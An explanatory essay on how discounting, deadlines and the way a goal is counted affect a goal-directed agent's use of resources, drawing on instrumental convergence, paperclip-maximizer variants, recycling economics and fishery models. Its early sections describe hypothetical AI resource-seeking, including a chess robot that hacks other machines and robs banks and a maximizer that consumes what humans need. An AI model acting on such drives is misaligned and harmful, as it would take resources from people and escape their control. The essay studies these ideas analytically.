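# How discount rates and deadlines affect the way goal-directed agents use resources

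## The question and the ideas it rests on

A goal-directed agent chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve some goal. A person saving for a house is one, and a firm that maximizes profit is roughly one. In much writing on advanced artificial intelligence, hypothetical machines fit the definition better than either. Whatever its goal, such an agent needs resources such as energy, materials and space, and it must choose how quickly to use them. It can cut down a whole forest this year or cut only what grows back each year, and it can empty a mine over a decade or over a thousand years.

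People who make this choice usually care about more than output: they like forests, have grandchildren, and obey laws. The narrower question is whether an agent that cares only about its goal, and treats a forest purely as a means, would still harvest only the yearly growth. It might if it looks far enough ahead, since an agent with a million years of work left has a strong reason not to ruin its own supplies. Testing whether this is right takes a few ideas from philosophy and economics.

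### Final goals, instrumental goals and convergence

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve a final goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses plane tickets to show that an agent needs no separate desire for the instrumental thing. Most people who buy a ticket want it only because they want to be somewhere else, so they stop wanting it if the trip is cancelled.

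Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include self-protection, but the most relevant to resource use are the drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. All computation and physical action takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and Omohundro wrote that "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources" (quoted in Arbital).

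Omohundro (2013) later considers a chess robot in *Rational agents have universal drives*. The robot values only winning games against good players. It runs on computers and could spend money on chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get more computers and money, if necessary by breaking into other machines and robbing banks. Omohundro adds that an agent will want resources sooner, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from taking them. Time also matters for efficiency, because an agent uses resources once to make an improvement and benefits from it for as long as it runs.

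Suppose a better furnace takes 500 units of output to develop and saves an agent 10 units a year. The agent recovers the 500 units after 50 years. An agent with a thousand years left should build the furnace, and an agent with only 20 years left should not, even though both have the same final goal and both count as efficient.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its present name and a more careful wording. He argues that certain instrumental values are convergent because attaining them would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes resources and better technology, by which he means more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests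 a psychological tug, which hardly anyone feels toward filing a tax return, though that is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies.

Bostrom also names exceptions. New technology is worth pursuing only if its benefits outweigh the effort of developing it, learning it and fitting it to what the agent already uses. An agent that can't easily acquire resources may do better not to try, and an agent that starts late may find that competitors have already secured everything within reach. In a footnote, he adds that an agent with a very high discount rate, which cares much less about later results than about earlier ones, might not think new technology worth the investment.

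Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's wording combines two claims. Goal Realization says that resources such as money or energy would help with most goals, and Goal Pursuit says that most agents would try to get them. Showing the first does not establish the second, which is harder to show because agents tend to have several goals at once. For example, Thorstad has many uses for money, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. Formal work has so far given the thesis qualified support. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some support for resource acquisition on the idealized assumption that generic resources help with any goal, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, finds that even agents with randomly selected desires lean toward choices that leave less to chance.

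An agent with a single goal and no scruples is much more likely than other agents to pursue whatever is useful to it. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary and very capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun retells the usual dark version of the story, in which the AI bears humanity no ill will but still turns everything within reach, including what humans need, into infrastructure for making clips. He then admits he suspects that a world committed to making paperclips would be "surprisingly rich".

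Versions of the paperclip maximizer differ in what they count. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* defines the score as the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts. In every version, a tree is worth only what it adds to the score, so if a maximizer spares a forest, the reason cannot be that it values trees for their own sake.

### Weighing later results against earlier ones

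Economists and computer scientists describe an agent's impatience with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies the value of a result by γ for each period of delay, so with yearly periods a paperclip t years away counts for γ^t of a paperclip today. An agent with γ = 1 does not discount. The discount rate, δ, expresses the same preference as a yearly rate, and for small rates γ is about 1 − δ. A yearly γ of 0.99 corresponds to a δ of about 1%. At that rate, a paperclip 10 years away keeps about 90% of its value, and one 100 years away keeps about 37%.

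An agent that discounts by one percent a year is patient over a human career, but not over the much longer spans in the paperclip story. At γ = 0.99, one clip today is worth as much as about 23,000 clips a thousand years from now.

An agent's horizon is how far ahead results still affect its choices. Discounting sets no exact cutoff, because γ^t never reaches zero, so a common convention defines the horizon as 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, that is 100 years. The same number is the sum of all the weights, 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, so one clip a year forever is worth as much to this agent as 100 clips today.

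*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a mathematical theory of an idealized learning agent, treats the choice of horizon as the only significant arbitrary element in its model. A designer could fix the agent's lifetime, but usually nobody knows the right lifetime beforehand, because how long people are willing to run a system often depends on how good its output is. Discounting only moves the arbitrary choice into the discount factor γ, because "every damping introduces a time scale."

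A deadline is a date after which nothing counts for the agent's goal. An agent with a deadline and no discounting gives full weight to everything up to that date, and its horizon shrinks as the date approaches. If the agent has a lifetime of m years, then in year k it has m − k + 1 years left, counting the current one. With m = 100, the horizon is 100 years in year 1 and ten years in year 91. A constant discount factor keeps the horizon the same, so an agent with γ = 0.99 looks about a century ahead in every year. Everyday talk of "short-term thinking" covers both deadlines and discounting, although an agent can have either one without the other, or both.

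### Stocks, yields and three meanings of "sustainable"

A renewable resource is a stock that regrows, such as fish or forest, and an exhaustible resource is one that does not, such as ore or stored energy. Sustainable use leaves a stock able to give the same yield indefinitely, while liquidation uses up the whole stock.

Suppose the paperclip maximizer smelts its iron with charcoal and controls a forest that holds 1,000 tonnes of wood and grows by 30 tonnes a year. Cutting 30 tonnes a year is sustainable, while cutting all 1,000 tonnes at once is liquidation. No rate of mining the iron ore under the hill is strictly sustainable, so the maximizer can only choose how fast to deplete it.

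Efficient use is not necessarily sustainable, because efficiency concerns how much the agent gets out of each tonne, not how many tonnes it leaves standing. The maximizer could strip the forest in one season without wasting any wood and still satisfy everything Omohundro wrote about making each atom and joule count.

The meaning of "sustainability" has shifted. Owe and Baum, in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*, trace the word to a 1713 forestry treatise by Hans Carl von Carlowitz about maintaining a lasting yield of timber. The 1987 report *Our Common Future*, led by Gro Harlem Brundtland, applied it to development that meets present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Owe and Baum think that anyone who uses the word should specify what to sustain, why, and for how long, but 74 of the 82 publications on AI and sustainability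 that they reviewed gave no time scale.

Sustainability can mean three different things. An agent can maintain a resource for its own later use, as a logging company does when it replants. It can leave a resource for other people, living now or not yet born. Or it can preserve an ecosystem for the ecosystem's own sake, even if nobody ever uses it. A single policy often serves several of these aims. Owe and Baum give the example of cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which benefits both people and ecosystems. But they also note that certain species could die out with little effect on human welfare, and the case for saving those species depends mainly on valuing nature for itself.

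The forest example shows how much the meanings can differ. The maximizer could replace the mixed woodland with rows of one fast-growing species, fence it off, and cut the growth every year for ten thousand years. By the standard of lasting yield, that would be exemplary forestry, even though the original woodland would be gone and nobody else would ever get a log.

An agent that cares only about its goal has no reason of its own to leave things for others or to protect nature as such. The only sustainability one could expect from that goal alone is that the agent keeps a stock for its own later use, and even that is not something it aims at. Owe and Baum distinguish sustaining a thing in some minimal form from making it the best it can be, and a maximizer tries to do the second. A paperclip maximizer, for example, will preserve a forest only where doing so produces the most paperclips.

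### The argument for conservation

The case for thinking that a far-sighted agent would conserve can be set out in four premises:

1. The agent's goal gives weight to late results.
2. A preserved stock yields more in total than a liquidated one.
3. Nothing else the agent could do with the stock yields more.
4. The agent expects to last and to keep control of the stock.

So the agent will use the stock sustainably.

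Premise 1 is a matter of degree. A maximizer with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per year gives a clip made 50 years from now about 61% of the weight of a clip made today, and gives a clip made a thousand years from now almost none. A maximizer whose goal is the number of clips in existence next New Year's Eve gives no weight to anything it could make after that night.

The forest illustrates premise 2. Liquidating the forest yields a single harvest of 1,000 tonnes of wood. Sustainable cutting yields 30 tonnes a year, so the running total passes 1,000 tonnes in year 34, and the forest is still there. After a thousand years the total is 30,000 tonnes. These totals are undiscounted.

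Premise 3 is needed because a plan can beat liquidation without being the best one. In Arbital's example, a traveler could get to San Francisco by paying $20,000 for a plane ticket, which beats staying at home, but someone else is selling the ticket for $400. A strategy counts as convergent only if no rival strategy serves most goals better. Arbital says a very general strategy, such as acquiring resources, is likely to pass this test, while a narrow one, such as mining them with pickaxes, could easily lose to an alternative. Cutting one forest at the rate it regrows is fairly narrow. The maximizer might instead clear the land for solar panels, or turn the timber into charcoal now to smelt iron for more machines, and premise 3 has to cover all such options.

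Premise 4 assumes that the maximizer keeps running and that it keeps control of the forest, and either condition can fail on its own. Someone might switch the maximizer off, or it might keep running but lose the forest to a fire or a rival in its second year. The hazard rate is the chance per year that the agent, or its control of a resource, comes to an end. It matters here because sustainable cutting delivers most of its wood late. In the example, an agent that cuts sustainably and loses the forest after ten years has collected 300 tonnes, when it could have collected 1,000 on the first day.

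## What the goal counts, and whether products can be reused

The argument for conservation assumes that the agent's goal gives weight to late results. For a paperclip maximizer, this depends on exactly what it counts, and "maximize paperclips" could describe several goals. Some favor keeping clips safe for as long as possible, while others favor melting them down. Using iron also doesn't necessarily use it up, because the metal remains in the finished clip and the agent may be able to reuse it.

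### Four ways to count paperclips

Suppose a maximizer can make either one clip that lasts 10,000 years or 10,000 clips that last one year each. Which is better depends on which of these quantities it maximizes:

- The production total is the number of clips ever made. This is the goal in Arun's story.
- The final count is the number of clips that exist on a set date.
- The steady-state count is the number that exist in the very distant future, once the number has more or less stopped changing.
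- Clip-time is the number of clips multiplied by how long each one lasts, as in the LessWrong definition.

If the goal counts total production, the short-lived clips score 10,000 and the single clip scores 1. If it counts clip-time, both options score 10,000 clip-years. If it counts the clips that exist in year 5,000, and the agent makes all the short-lived clips at the start, the single clip scores 1 and the short-lived clips score 0. If it counts the clips that exist in the steady state, and that state arrives after year 10,000, both options score 0.

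A production maximizer has no use for durability. A clip that snaps a second after it is made counts in full, and a tougher clip might be worse if it takes more energy to melt. The agent has no reason to repair a clip unless a repaired clip counts as a new one, but it has good reason to recycle old clips into new ones. It never reaches a point where it has made enough, so it stops only when it runs out of metal or energy.

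An agent that maximizes the final count needs its clips to last only until the date of the count. Clips that it makes and loses before then add nothing, so it can keep its metal as machines for most of the time and turn it into clips near the end.

The steady-state count also ignores everything that happens along the way, but it includes only clips that are close to permanent. The agent would therefore put a lot of resources into durable materials, protection and repair. It has no inherent preference for making a clip today rather than in a million years, as long as the clip survives. It might still hurry, because a clip it moves somewhere safe now is more likely to survive than one it plans to move in ten years.

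Clip-time rewards an agent for making clips early and for making them last. Making a clip a year later loses one clip-year, and a repair that makes an old clip last another year adds as much as a new clip that lasts a year. Once all the available metal is in clips, the agent stops manufacturing and turns to maintenance.

An agent that counts clips, regardless of their mass, will make the smallest ones that can still hold paper. Arun imagines machines that save material this way. Using half as much wire per clip doubles a production maximizer's output, however flimsy the clips are. It increases total clip-time only if each thin clip lasts more than half as long as a thick one.

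An agent that counts existing clips may keep using resources even after it reaches its target. Bostrom has pointed out that an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million clips can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it may keep checking. If it has no other goal, it has no other use for the resources that checking takes. A set date helps, because checks after that date can't change the number of clips that existed on it.

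### Melting clips down to make more

Suppose the maximizer has metal for 1,000 clips and recovers 95% of the metal each time it melts them down. It makes 1,000 clips in the first round, 950 in the second and about 902 in the third. If it carries on indefinitely, the total is

1,000 + 950 + 902.5 + … = 1,000/(1 − 0.95) = 20,000.

With recycling, metal that is enough for 1,000 clips can be used to make 20,000 in total, although no more than 1,000 ever exist at once. An agent that maximizes total production will therefore recycle to reach 20,000, while one that wants as many clips as possible to exist makes 1,000 and stops.

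The table compares two policies over a century, with one round a year. It assumes that clips don't wear out and melting takes no time. The steady-state row assumes that the agent continues the same policy after the century.

| What the goal counts | Make 1,000 clips and keep them | Melt and remake all clips every year |
|---|---|---|
| Clips ever made | 1,000 | about 19,900 |
| Clips existing at the end of year 100 | 1,000 | about 6 |
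| Clips existing in the steady state | 1,000 | 0 |
| Clip-years over the century | 100,000 | about 19,900 |

Real clips wear out, so an agent that keeps its clips also has to recycle. Suppose 1% of them break each year and the agent melts only the broken ones. Melting loses 5% of the metal in those clips, so the agent loses 0.05% of its metal a year and takes almost 1,400 years to lose half. An agent that melts all its clips every year loses half its metal in about 14 years.

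The agent that waits for its clips to break before melting them also makes 20,000 clips in total. Melting a clip loses a twentieth of its metal, whether the agent does it after one year or after a hundred, so metal for 1,000 clips can cover 20,000 such losses. A production maximizer that doesn't discount and expects to run forever therefore gains nothing by melting its clips early. One that does melt them early must have a deadline, discount future production, or face a risk of losing the metal.

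A deadline of ten rounds cuts the total to 20,000 × (1 − 0.95^10), or about 8,000 clips. Discounting works differently. If the agent has no deadline but discounts by a factor of 0.9 per round, it can still make all 20,000, but they are worth only as much to it as about 6,900 clips made at once:

1,000/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 6,900.

The deadline and discounting both make avoiding waste less worthwhile, as a short lifetime did in the earlier furnace example. Suppose a better furnace would raise recovery from 95% to 99%, but building it would permanently take up 300 of the 1,000 clips' worth of metal. An agent with no deadline and no discounting should build it, because its total output would rise from 20,000 clips to 70,000. With the ten-round deadline, the better furnace would reduce the total from about 8,000 to about 6,700. With the discount factor of 0.9 and no deadline, it would reduce the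 discounted total from about 6,900 to about 6,400.

Energy can run out before the metal does. Suppose each round takes 30 tonnes of wood for charcoal, no matter how little metal is in the furnace. An agent with 300 tonnes of wood and no other fuel can run ten rounds, so it makes about 8,000 clips, the same as it would with a ten-round deadline. Even if it recovered all the metal, it would make only 10,000.

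The same furnace changes the value of the forest in the earlier example, because a lasting supply of one resource isn't worth much to an agent that is running out of another. If the agent cuts down all 1,000 tonnes, it has fuel for 33 rounds and makes about 16,300 clips. If it cuts only the yearly growth of 30 tonnes, it can run one round a year forever and approach 20,000 clips. Over a thousand years, sustainable cutting gives 30 times as much wood as cutting it all down, but only about 23% more clips, because hardly any metal is left to melt in the later rounds.

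### Melting clips down to build machines

Recycling clips as raw material gets the most use out of a fixed stock of metal. An agent can also melt clips down to make capital, such as a ship that reaches more metal. This can help even if the goal is to have as many clips as possible in existence.

Suppose the maximizer has 1,000 clips and can melt 200 of them to build a ship. After 50 years, the ship reaches an asteroid and turns it into 10,000 new clips. For simplicity, let the ship never return and let no clip wear out. Whether the agent should build the ship then depends on what it counts:

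- If it maximizes the final count in year 40, the ship would leave it with 800 clips instead of 1,000, so it should not build one.
- If the date is year 60, the ship would leave it with 10,800 clips, so it should build one.
- If it maximizes clip-time, the ship costs it 200 clip-years a year for 50 years, or 10,000 in all. After that, it has 9,800 more clips than it would have had, and it makes up the loss in just over a year.
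- If it maximizes the production total and recovers 95% of the metal each round, the metal in the ship could have yielded 4,000 clips over time. The metal from the asteroid could yield 200,000.

In these cases, destroying clips is a kind of investment. Selling a clip can be one too, even to a buyer who will melt it, if the agent can use the money to have two more made. The formula 1,000/(1 − 0.95) doesn't limit such investments, because it assumes a fixed amount of metal, which a ship can increase.

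The agent will dismantle any machine, including a ship or a copy of itself, once the machine is less useful than the clips the agent could make from it. An agent that does not discount at all may never make clips if it keeps finding better machines to build.

### When recycling starts to pay

Economists have studied recycling with similar mathematics. Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1974), in *Use Patterns for Depletable and Recycleable Resources*, asked how a competitive market would use a fixed supply of a reusable resource. Resources range from those such as oil, which people can burn only once, to diamonds, which lose nothing with use, so the whole stock of diamonds should be in use all the time.

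Between these extremes are resources such as chemical catalysts. If people use a quantity of a catalyst, only a fraction f of it is available for the next period. For an original stock Q, the total effective supply is

Q + Qf + Qf² + … = Q/(1 − f),

which is where the figure of 20,000 clips comes from. Using one unit for a period amounts to using up 1 − f units for good. With f = 0.95, making a clip and later melting it uses up a twentieth of a clip's worth of metal. Weinstein and Zeckhauser point out one way in which a reusable stock is worse than a single larger one: nobody can use more than Q at once.

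In that model, recycling is free. A second version adds a cost of recycling and a cost of extracting the resource from the ground. If recycling costs more than extraction, the market uses up all the fresh material before it begins to recycle. While mining continues, the price of using a unit for one period, minus the cost of extracting it, rises at the rate of interest. If recycling is cheaper, nobody mines more as long as the material already above ground can meet demand.

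In Weinstein and Zeckhauser's most general model, mining gets more expensive as more of the resource is extracted. At first people only mine. Later they mine and recycle at the same time, and if they ever extract everything, they only recycle. In 1974, Weinstein and Zeckhauser thought no material had reached that last stage.

A paperclip maximizer also has to compare the energy needed to use new and recycled material, even if it never trades with anyone. Suppose it discounts future clips, and needs two units of energy to make a clip from ore but five to remake one from an old clip. It will use the ore that takes less energy first. Recycling is therefore poor evidence that an agent is conserving ore, because it may already have emptied the mine.

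The market model is a less reliable guide to how quickly a maximizer would use the metal. Owners in a market hold some material back because they expect a higher price later, when it is scarcer. The price rises with scarcity because buyers pay less for each additional unit when supplies are plentiful. A production maximizer values the millionth clip as much as the first. If it discounts at all, and has no better use for the metal later, it will turn all the metal it can reach into clips as soon as possible.

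*Recycling and Exhaustible Resources* adds to earlier work on mining and recycling the possibility that recycling gets more expensive as the amount of material in circulation falls. The charcoal furnace is a simple example. In the first round, 30 tonnes of wood make 1,000 clips, at 30 kilograms per clip. By round 34, the same amount of wood makes about 184 clips, at 163 kilograms each.

### Whether complete recycling is possible

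When Weinstein and Zeckhauser add a cost of recycling, they also assume that recycling loses no material, so people can reuse everything they have mined, for a price. If a production maximizer could recycle without loss and had a lasting supply of energy, the limit of 20,000 clips would disappear.

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen thought complete recycling was physically impossible. He argued that in a closed system, which can exchange energy with its surroundings but not matter, matter always degrades from an available state to an unavailable one, from which nobody can recycle it. A closed system that did mechanical work at a steady rate forever would be a new kind of perpetual motion machine. *The Material Entropy and the Fourth Law of Thermodynamics* (2023) defends this principle as a fourth law of thermodynamics.

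Kenneth Boulding, another economist, denied that there was any such law. *The Material Entropy and the Fourth Law of Thermodynamics* quotes a passage in which he observes that people can use energy to concentrate scattered matter, as they do when they take nitrogen from the air and magnesium from the sea. He concludes that a system that reuses all its waste as inputs is at least conceivable, though running it would take energy and information.

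Others who argue that complete recycling is impossible cite the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out getting useful work indefinitely without a supply of usable energy. Sá Earp and Romeiro (2013) argue in *The Entropy Law and the impossibility of perpetual economic growth* that every round of production and recycling must leave some matter and energy in the environment, because otherwise production would be a perpetual motion machine. *Thermodynamic Roots of Economics*, from CASSE, a group that advocates an economy that does not grow, also claims that the second law rules out perfect recycling.

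Ayres (1999), in *The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth*, argues that the second law sets no such limit. But he says a stable system of total recycling needs an outside source of usable energy, such as the sun, and a large stockpile of inactive materials.

Ayres seems to be right about the second law. A furnace that runs on sunlight isn't a perpetual motion machine, even if it recovers every atom of iron, because the sun supplies the energy for the work. Showing that some matter must still be lost requires something like Georgescu-Roegen's additional law, and Boulding's examples count against that law. The examples don't show that complete recycling would be cheap, or that anyone could do it with every material.

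A small model shows why a stockpile might be necessary. Suppose the 5% of metal that the maximizer fails to recover each round goes onto a waste heap, and that with enough solar power it can extract 1% of the heap's metal per round. The heap yields almost nothing at first, but it grows until it holds five times as much metal as the clips do. From then on, the maximizer extracts as much metal from the heap each round as it adds. If there is enough metal for 1,000 clips in total, it ends up making about 167 clips per round, forever, while the metal for the other 833 stays on the heap.

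In the first ten rounds, the heap would increase total production only from about 8,025 clips to 8,075. After a thousand rounds, the total would be about 180,000, compared with 20,000 without the heap. The physics of complete recycling therefore matters a great deal to a production maximizer that looks a thousand rounds ahead, but very little to one with a ten-round deadline.

### Whether decay makes maximization impossible

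Decay might seem a more basic problem for the paperclip maximizer, whose goal is to fill the universe with clips. A clip made of wire one atom thick would break as soon as a single atom moved, and a clip as large as the Moon would collapse under its own gravity. Ordinary clips avoid both problems at first, but a big enough pile of them would form a planet with a molten core, and cosmic rays would damage clips scattered through space. If clips eventually break down faster than the agent can make them, one could conclude that maximizing paperclips is impossible and that the thought experiment has nothing to teach about the real world.

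This confuses maximizing with increasing without limit. To maximize something is to get as much of it as possible, and a physical limit only helps determine how much that is. If clips decay, maximizing them includes protecting and replacing them. If they destroy one another when too close together, the agent should store them further apart.

The number of existing clips has a limit even if they break at a constant rate. Suppose the agent can make 50 clips a year, has plenty of metal, and loses 1% of its existing clips to breakage each year. The number of clips rises toward 5,000, the point at which 50 break each year and 50 new ones replace them. For an agent that cares about existing clips, doubling its output and halving the rate of breakage are equally good in the long run, because either would raise the limit to 10,000.

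The objection is a problem for one of the four goals, the steady-state count. If all matter eventually decays beyond recovery, that count is zero whatever the agent does. Every plan then gets the same score, so the agent has no reason to prefer one use of its metal to another. Plans would still score differently on the production total, clip-time and the final count on any earlier date.

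## How the discount rate decides between living on a stock and using it up

The forest in the earlier example holds 1,000 tonnes of wood and grows by 30 tonnes a year. Without discounting, cutting only the growth yields more in total than a single clear-cut from year 34 onwards, but if the agent discounts future wood, the yearly cut may never catch up. At a discount rate of δ, one tonne a year forever is worth 1/δ tonnes today, so the yearly cut is worth 30/δ tonnes. At 1% that comes to 3,000 tonnes, three times the clear-cut. At 3% the two plans are worth the same, and at 5% the yearly cut is worth only 600 tonnes, so the agent should clear-cut the forest.

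An owner can also take part of a stock and live on the growth of the rest. How fast the rest grows usually depends on its size. Economists worked out the best amount to leave in fisheries, and their answer applies to any stock that regrows.

### The rule for a single owner

Consider a lake with one owner, who can catch fish at no cost and wants as many tonnes as possible, discounted at δ. In the standard model, called logistic growth, a stock of x tonnes grows each year by

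F(x) = r·x·(1 − x/K).

Here K is the capacity, the largest stock the lake can support, and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. A few fish in a big lake have plenty of food and multiply at almost r. This rate falls as the lake fills, and reaches zero at K. The stock adds the most tonnes per year at half capacity. If K is 1,000 tonnes and r is 5% a year, 500 tonnes of fish add 12.5 tonnes a year, which is the maximum sustainable yield.

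Starting from a full lake, the owner catches fish until x tonnes are left, and from then on catches only the growth. In today's tonnes, the plan is worth

(K − x) + F(x)/δ.

Leaving one more tonne in the lake costs the owner a tonne today, but it usually makes the stock grow faster. If the lake holds 100 tonnes, one more tonne adds about 40 kilograms of growth a year. Economists call this the marginal growth and write it F′(x). Forty kilograms a year forever is worth exactly one tonne today if δ is 4%, and more than a tonne if δ is lower. The owner should therefore keep leaving fish in the lake until the marginal growth has fallen to the discount rate:

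F′(x) = δ.

For logistic growth, F′(x) = r(1 − 2x/K). It starts at r in a nearly empty lake and falls to zero at half capacity, where another fish takes as much food from the others as it adds in growth. Setting it equal to δ and solving for x gives the best stock:

x* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r).

| Discount rate | Stock the owner keeps | Catch per year after that | Value of the plan today |
|---|---|---|---|
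| 0 | 500 tonnes | 12.5 tonnes | no finite value |
| 1% | 400 tonnes | 12 tonnes | 1,800 tonnes |
| 2% | 300 tonnes | 10.5 tonnes | 1,225 tonnes |
| 4% | 100 tonnes | 4.5 tonnes | 1,012.5 tonnes |
| 5% or more | none | none | 1,000 tonnes |

The first row shows what the formula gives when δ is zero, although comparing undiscounted totals over an endless future requires other methods. In the last row, even the fastest-growing fish in the lake grow more slowly than the discount rate. Conserving has almost no advantage even before the rate gets that high. At 4%, sparing the last 100 tonnes is worth only 12.5 tonnes more than emptying the lake, and a guard who cost half a tonne of fish a year would cancel that advantage.

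The rule sets the size of the stock to keep, which is safer than setting a fixed yearly catch. Pollock warns that always fishing at the maximum sustainable rate would be "very perilous". If the owner takes 12.5 tonnes every year and a disease reduces the stock to 450 tonnes, the remaining fish grow by less than 12.5 tonnes a year. The same catch then shrinks the stock a little more each year until no fish are left.

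The owner should fish as fast as possible if the lake holds more than x*, and not at all if it holds less, until the stock reaches x*. If δ is 1% and earlier overfishing has left 100 tonnes, the lake has to stay closed for about 36 years before the stock reaches x*, which is 400 tonnes.

Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, recount how economists came to accept these results. A 1962 study of the Pacific halibut fishery by James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner concluded that a private owner would never push a stock below the level of maximum sustainable yield, however high the owner's discount rate. The mathematician Colin Clark disputed this, showing in work including *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973) that an owner with secure control of a species could sometimes make the most money by wiping it out. Clark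 and Munro (1975), in *The economics of fishing and modern capital theory*, then derived the general rule, which reduces to F′(x) = δ when harvesting costs nothing. Munro and Sumaila report that a leading economics journal had earlier rejected that paper "with scorn".

### Harvest costs

Fish usually become harder to find as they become scarcer. Suppose that when x tonnes are in the lake, catching one tonne costs the owner as much as 100/x tonnes of fish are worth. The cost is then equivalent to a tenth of a tonne when the lake is full and half a tonne when 200 tonnes are left. At 100 tonnes, catching another tonne costs as much as it is worth, so the owner never takes the last 100 tonnes.

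A fish left in the lake now does two things for the owner. It adds to growth, and it makes every later catch cheaper, which Munro and Sumaila call the marginal stock effect. The owner should leave fish until the extra yearly profit from one more tonne, divided by δ, equals the profit from catching that tonne today. With the same lake, the best stocks are:

| Discount rate | Costless harvest | Costs that rise as the stock thins |
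|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 tonnes | 550 tonnes |
| 1% | 400 tonnes | 471 tonnes |
| 4% | 100 tonnes | 289 tonnes |
| 5% | none | 250 tonnes |
| 20% | none | 127 tonnes |

Even a very impatient owner now leaves some fish. As the discount rate δ rises without limit, the stock falls toward 100 tonnes, the level at which fishing stops being profitable.

Rising catch costs protect a fish stock from extinction only if the last fish cost more to catch than they are worth. Otherwise, a high enough discount rate still leads to extinction. Rising costs can push the threshold above r, the growth rate of a small stock, but Clark showed that a discount rate above 2r is always enough. The factor of two applies when the last fish are barely worth catching. In that case, leaving 1% more fish in a very small stock raises both the yearly growth and the profit per fish by about 1%, so the yearly profit rises by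 about 2%. For blue whales, which Clark used as an example, the estimated growth rate was 10% a year, so extinction became the most profitable plan at interest rates above 21% (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21).

Economists still disagree about how much harvesting costs protect a stock in practice. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, examined an earlier model in which an owner should exterminate a species that grows slowly enough. He found that this result depended on special assumptions about harvest technology, and that under a more standard assumption even a very slow-growing species should survive. In 2007, Quentin Grafton and colleagues claimed to have evidence that the most profitable stock size in real fisheries is larger than the one that gives the maximum sustainable yield, and that extinction is therefore no threat even at high discount rates.

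Clark and his colleagues replied that whether extinction can be optimal depends on two numbers, which Munro and Sumaila call α and β. A 1% increase in fishing effort raises the catch by α%, and a 1% increase in the stock raises it by β%. If α and β add up to more than 1, extinction is not optimal at any discount rate. If they add up to 1 or less, extinction is optimal for some combination of prices, costs and discount rates. Grafton's group had itself estimated a sum of exactly 1 for one of the fisheries in the 2007 article.

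Small fish that swim in dense schools have a low β, because a boat that finds a school can fill its nets even when few schools are left. Trees are also easy to find. Better technology weakens the protection too. If the owner of the lake cuts the cost of catching fish by 90%, the best stock at a 5% discount rate falls from 250 tonnes to about 73. Omohundro and Bostrom expect most capable agents to improve their tools, and an agent that does so may remove one of its own reasons to conserve.

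### Diminishing returns and fragile stocks

So far, the owner has valued each tonne of fish equally. People usually value an extra fish less when they already have many, which gives them a reason to spread the catch over time.

Manzoor (2017), in *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance*, solved a case with strongly diminishing returns, in which each doubling of the yearly catch adds the same amount of value. If the resource's growth rate r is higher than the discount rate δ, the optimal stock settles at (K/2)(1 − δ/r), the same level as in the costless fishery, but the owner approaches it gradually. If δ is equal to r or higher, the optimal plan shrinks the stock toward zero, whatever its starting size.

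Diminishing returns still make the stock disappear much more slowly. Suppose r is 5% and δ is 6%. An owner who values every tonne equally empties the lake at once. In Manzoor's model, the owner eventually catches about 6% of the remaining fish each year while they grow by about 5%, so the stock halves roughly every 70 years.

Other forms of diminishing returns can make it optimal to preserve the stock. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser studied cases where the net benefit isn't proportional to the harvest. They found that when the discount rate exceeds the species' growth potential, extinction is optimal if the stock starts out small, but not necessarily if it starts out large.

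Some species can't recover once their numbers fall below a minimum, perhaps because the survivors can't find mates. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) shows that the most profitable plan for a small enough stock of such a species is to harvest it to extinction, whatever the discount rate. In the extreme case, the stock is already below the minimum and will die out anyway, so the owner gains nothing by leaving it alone.

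A paperclip maximizer that counts total production values each extra paperclip as much as the last, so it has no reason to prefer a steady supply of wood. Unless something else limits how fast it can use wood or makes the last trees hard to reach, it acts like the owner who can fish for free.

A public manager of the lake, unlike the maximizer, might also value the continued existence of the fish. Munro and Sumaila say this can effectively limit depletion even when harvest costs don't depend on the stock.

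### Why patience is not enough

In 1954, the economist Anthony Scott wrote that "natural resources are the capital of a region" and that conserving them is an investment, like building machines. The comparison can also count against conservation, because an owner who treats a forest as an investment will sell it if machines pay better.

Suppose the maximizer doesn't discount and wants as many clips as possible a century from now. It can turn wood into machines that build more machines. Its stock of machines, measured by the tonnes of wood that went into them, grows by 5% a year, while the forest still grows by 30 tonnes a year, or 3%.

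If the maximizer fells the forest and puts all the wood into machines, it has about 131,500 tonnes of machines after 100 years. If it cuts only the growth each year and invests that, it has about 78,300 tonnes of machines, plus the 1,000 tonnes of standing wood. Felling the forest is ahead after the first year, with a total of 1,050 tonnes to 1,030, and the gap widens every year. A longer time horizon therefore makes conservation look worse, as long as the machines keep growing at that rate.

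With logistic growth, the machines' growth rate g replaces δ in the fishery rule. The agent should keep the stock at which the marginal growth of the fish equals g, which is (K/2)(1 − g/r). If r is 5% and machines grow by 4% a year, a perfectly patient agent keeps 100 tonnes of fish, the same as an agent that has no machines and discounts at 4%. If machines grow by 5% a year or more, the patient agent keeps none.

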